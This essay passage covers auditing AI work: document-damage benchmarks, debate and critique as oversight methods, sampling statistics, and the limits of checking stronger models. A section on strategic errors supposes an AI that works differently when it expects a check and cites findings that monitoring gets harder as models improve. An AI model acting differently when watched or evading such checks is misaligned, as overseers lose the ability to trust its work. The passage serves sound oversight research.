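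Weaker models mainly deleted content, while leading models mainly altered it. A program that counts ledger entries before and after an edit would catch a deletion but not a wrong amount. An AI reviewer given both versions was not much help either. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. When the two documents were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the program's scores. AI judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked much like the originals.

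A high score doesn't prove that the model did the edit well, because a half-finished edit can be easier to undo. An AI judge found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six steps. But the test may be harsher than ordinary office work, where few ledgers would go through 20 major reorganizations without anyone looking at them.

After the study attracted attention, Microsoft Research published a clarification in May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with limited human checking. The benchmark does not measure overall model ability, task completion or user satisfaction, and the researchers don't consider it an argument against using AI at work. They put the damage at 19% to 34% for strong models, and under 1% for Python code. They argue that working products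 can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools, but they don't measure the reduction. In the original study, basic tools for running code and editing files made four GPT models perform slightly worse, although Microsoft Research cautions that this simple set-up does not represent commercial systems.

All 19 models date from April 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so current models very likely do better. Long documents may remain a problem. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens, which is much shorter than a typical credit agreement.

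*Staying on Task* (September 2026), a different test, had seven open models process documents of about 65,000 tokens and write outputs almost as long. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got everything right in 41 of 240 documents (17%), and four models never did. The researchers had turned reasoning off or as low as they could, and requiring every item to be right is a harsh standard. If each document had 1,000 items and errors were independent, an error rate of 0.18% per item would leave only about 17% of documents fully correct.

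A source can also go missing when one AI passes work to another. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested models that had inherited out-of-date notes from an earlier stage of a task. Stronger models relied less on the old notes, apparently because they compared them with current ones. When no current notes were available, the old notes made every model perform worse. A more capable AI is evidently better at using a source, but it still needs access to one to avoid being misled by outdated information.

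### When the checker cannot judge the answer

At about 46 seconds a field, an audit of 300 fields takes about four hours. An audit of 300 engineering designs would take 600 working days if an expert needed two days to review each one. More time doesn't help when the checker doesn't know enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

One proposed remedy is the critique, in which a model lists possible faults in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also included some made-up flaws. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm about a contract in a minute by opening the clause, but may need another two days to rule out one about a design.

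Another remedy is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling it convincingly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. In a 2023 study, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. A 2024 study without a hidden text found no consistent benefit over letting the judge answer alone.

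Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiment used 100 questions on little-known scientific and technical developments, each with one true and one false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Some judges read a debate, and others questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend an assigned answer. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across all versions of the experiment.

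| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, after questioning an adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group vote after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the 57.6% in the first row is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply 92 judges in that row, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. Some of the gain may also be luck, because that group happened to start so low.

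More confident people were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organization could use these ratings to send less confident judgments to an expert, although about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

The single adviser was a weak baseline because it had to defend the false answer as often as the true one. In ordinary use, a person would let the model give its own answer, which would usually have been right on these questions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the true answer 92.9% of the time before it read any debate.

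*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping human judges against the more natural alternative of letting them simply consult a strong model. In two studies, the assisted groups did no better overall than people who consulted the model. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading model in which an oversight method had beaten simple consultation.

The right comparison depends on why the person is checking. If the model is honest and usually right, it is hard to do better than asking it, but someone who trusted the model that much would have little need for oversight. Debate is meant for cases where the model may be arguing for a wrong answer, so the assigned adviser is the fairer comparison there.

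AI judges have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. People who followed a debate were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance). Both models already knew most of the answers, so these results are weak evidence of how debate affects a judge that doesn't know them.

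### When items are few or varied

An audit sample estimates an error rate by treating each record as one of many similar ones. Suppose an AI recommends which companies a manufacturer should buy, and the manufacturer follows five recommendations in a year. Even if all five turn out well, the AI could be wrong up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence, because an AI with that error rate would get five in a row right about 5% of the time (0.55^5). There are no more cases to check, so the manufacturer would have to examine the reasoning behind each recommendation.

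Auditing a large number of items doesn't help if they differ too much. In DELEGATE-52, 17 of the 19 models edited Python code almost without loss, but even the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. A company that audited only its AI's work on code would learn almost nothing about how well the AI handles ledgers. It needs a separate sample for each kind of work, and rare kinds may not provide enough items to audit.

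### When errors depend on the checker

The extraction errors in the earlier sections look like ordinary mistakes, which the models would have made whether or not anyone checked. Audit sampling relies on this, because if an AI worked differently when it expected a check, the sample would measure only the work it did when expecting one.

Planted errors would also be less useful, because they show how well a checker catches mistakes that somebody thought to plant, which may not resemble the errors an AI makes to mislead people. Confidence scores and explanations would be even less reliable, because they come from the system being checked. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, several properties that people rely on to monitor AI systems are weakening.

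### The argument that audit habits transfer

Nobody needs to understand how a model works to use random checks, planted errors and independent readers, or to measure the residual error rate. These methods also remain practical as volume grows, because the size of a useful sample hardly depends on the size of the archive. A company whose AI writes software could plant some bugs among 300 random changes, have engineers examine the changes in depth, and have two engineers review part of the sample separately. It could then estimate how many bugs reach its customers.

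Oversight researchers already work in a similar way. Carro and colleagues knew which answers were false, so their experiment in effect tested the judges with planted errors. Researchers can sometimes measure damage without an answer key, as the round trips in DELEGATE-52 show. The false report of 100% accuracy at the Department of Veterans Affairs had little to do with how capable the software was, so an organization with a much better AI could make the same mistake.

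The main weakness of this argument is that an audit depends on the auditor's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer rejects 58% of wrong answers but also 42% of right ones, which is roughly how the debate judges would perform if they were equally accurate on both. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, this reviewer rejects 42.8% of its answers. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer rejects 43.6%. The company would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect that its AI's error rate had doubled. Someone checking a date against a contract is far more accurate, which is much of the reason auditing works in extraction.

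A company could first test its reviewers with planted errors, which would reveal a reviewer this poor within a hundred items or so. The company would then know not to rely on the audit, but it would still have no way to check the work.

### The argument that they fail

Rare but disastrous errors are hard to rule out by checking. To show with 95% confidence that such an error occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, an organization needs about 300,000 checks without finding one. At two hours each, that is about 300 years of one person's work. An organization can instead check by risk, as financial auditors do when they sample transactions by monetary value. For example, a company could review every payment above $1 million and only a sample of the rest. This requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous, and the manufacturer might not have counted a notice period among them.

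Another objection is that models can share errors, and people will want to use AI to check work that they cannot check themselves. As earlier sections showed, two models can make the same mistake on a contract, but a person can still check the document. For a difficult design, there may be nobody who can tell whether the models are right.

Discussion between models can make this worse. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. Copies in the minority switched sides during the discussion 25.1% of the time, and copies in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minorities switched from the true belief to the false one more often than the reverse. Instructed beliefs may not behave like real ones, so the exact rates matter less than the general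 pattern.

Panels of different models did somewhat better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% with seven different judges, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. For people, a vote after the debate worked well and further discussion added nothing. This supports the old audit rule that readers should record their answers before they see anyone else's. The rule doesn't catch errors that all the readers share. Catching those takes a check based on different information, such as running software as well as reading it, or building and testing a prototype of a design.

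The objection about strategic errors is the hardest to answer. An auditor can choose the sample at random after the work is finished, so the choice cannot have influenced the work. This takes little extra effort and keeps the statistics valid. But the auditor still has to recognize the errors in the sample, which may get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study that tested oversight in four games, including debate and the party game Mafia. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

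Games differ greatly from contracts and engineering, so the size of that decline may not carry over. An organization can look for the same trend in its own work by planting a new set of errors each time it adopts a stronger model and having that model write some of them. If its checkers catch 80% of the planted errors one year and 50% the next, its old estimate of the residual error rate no longer holds.
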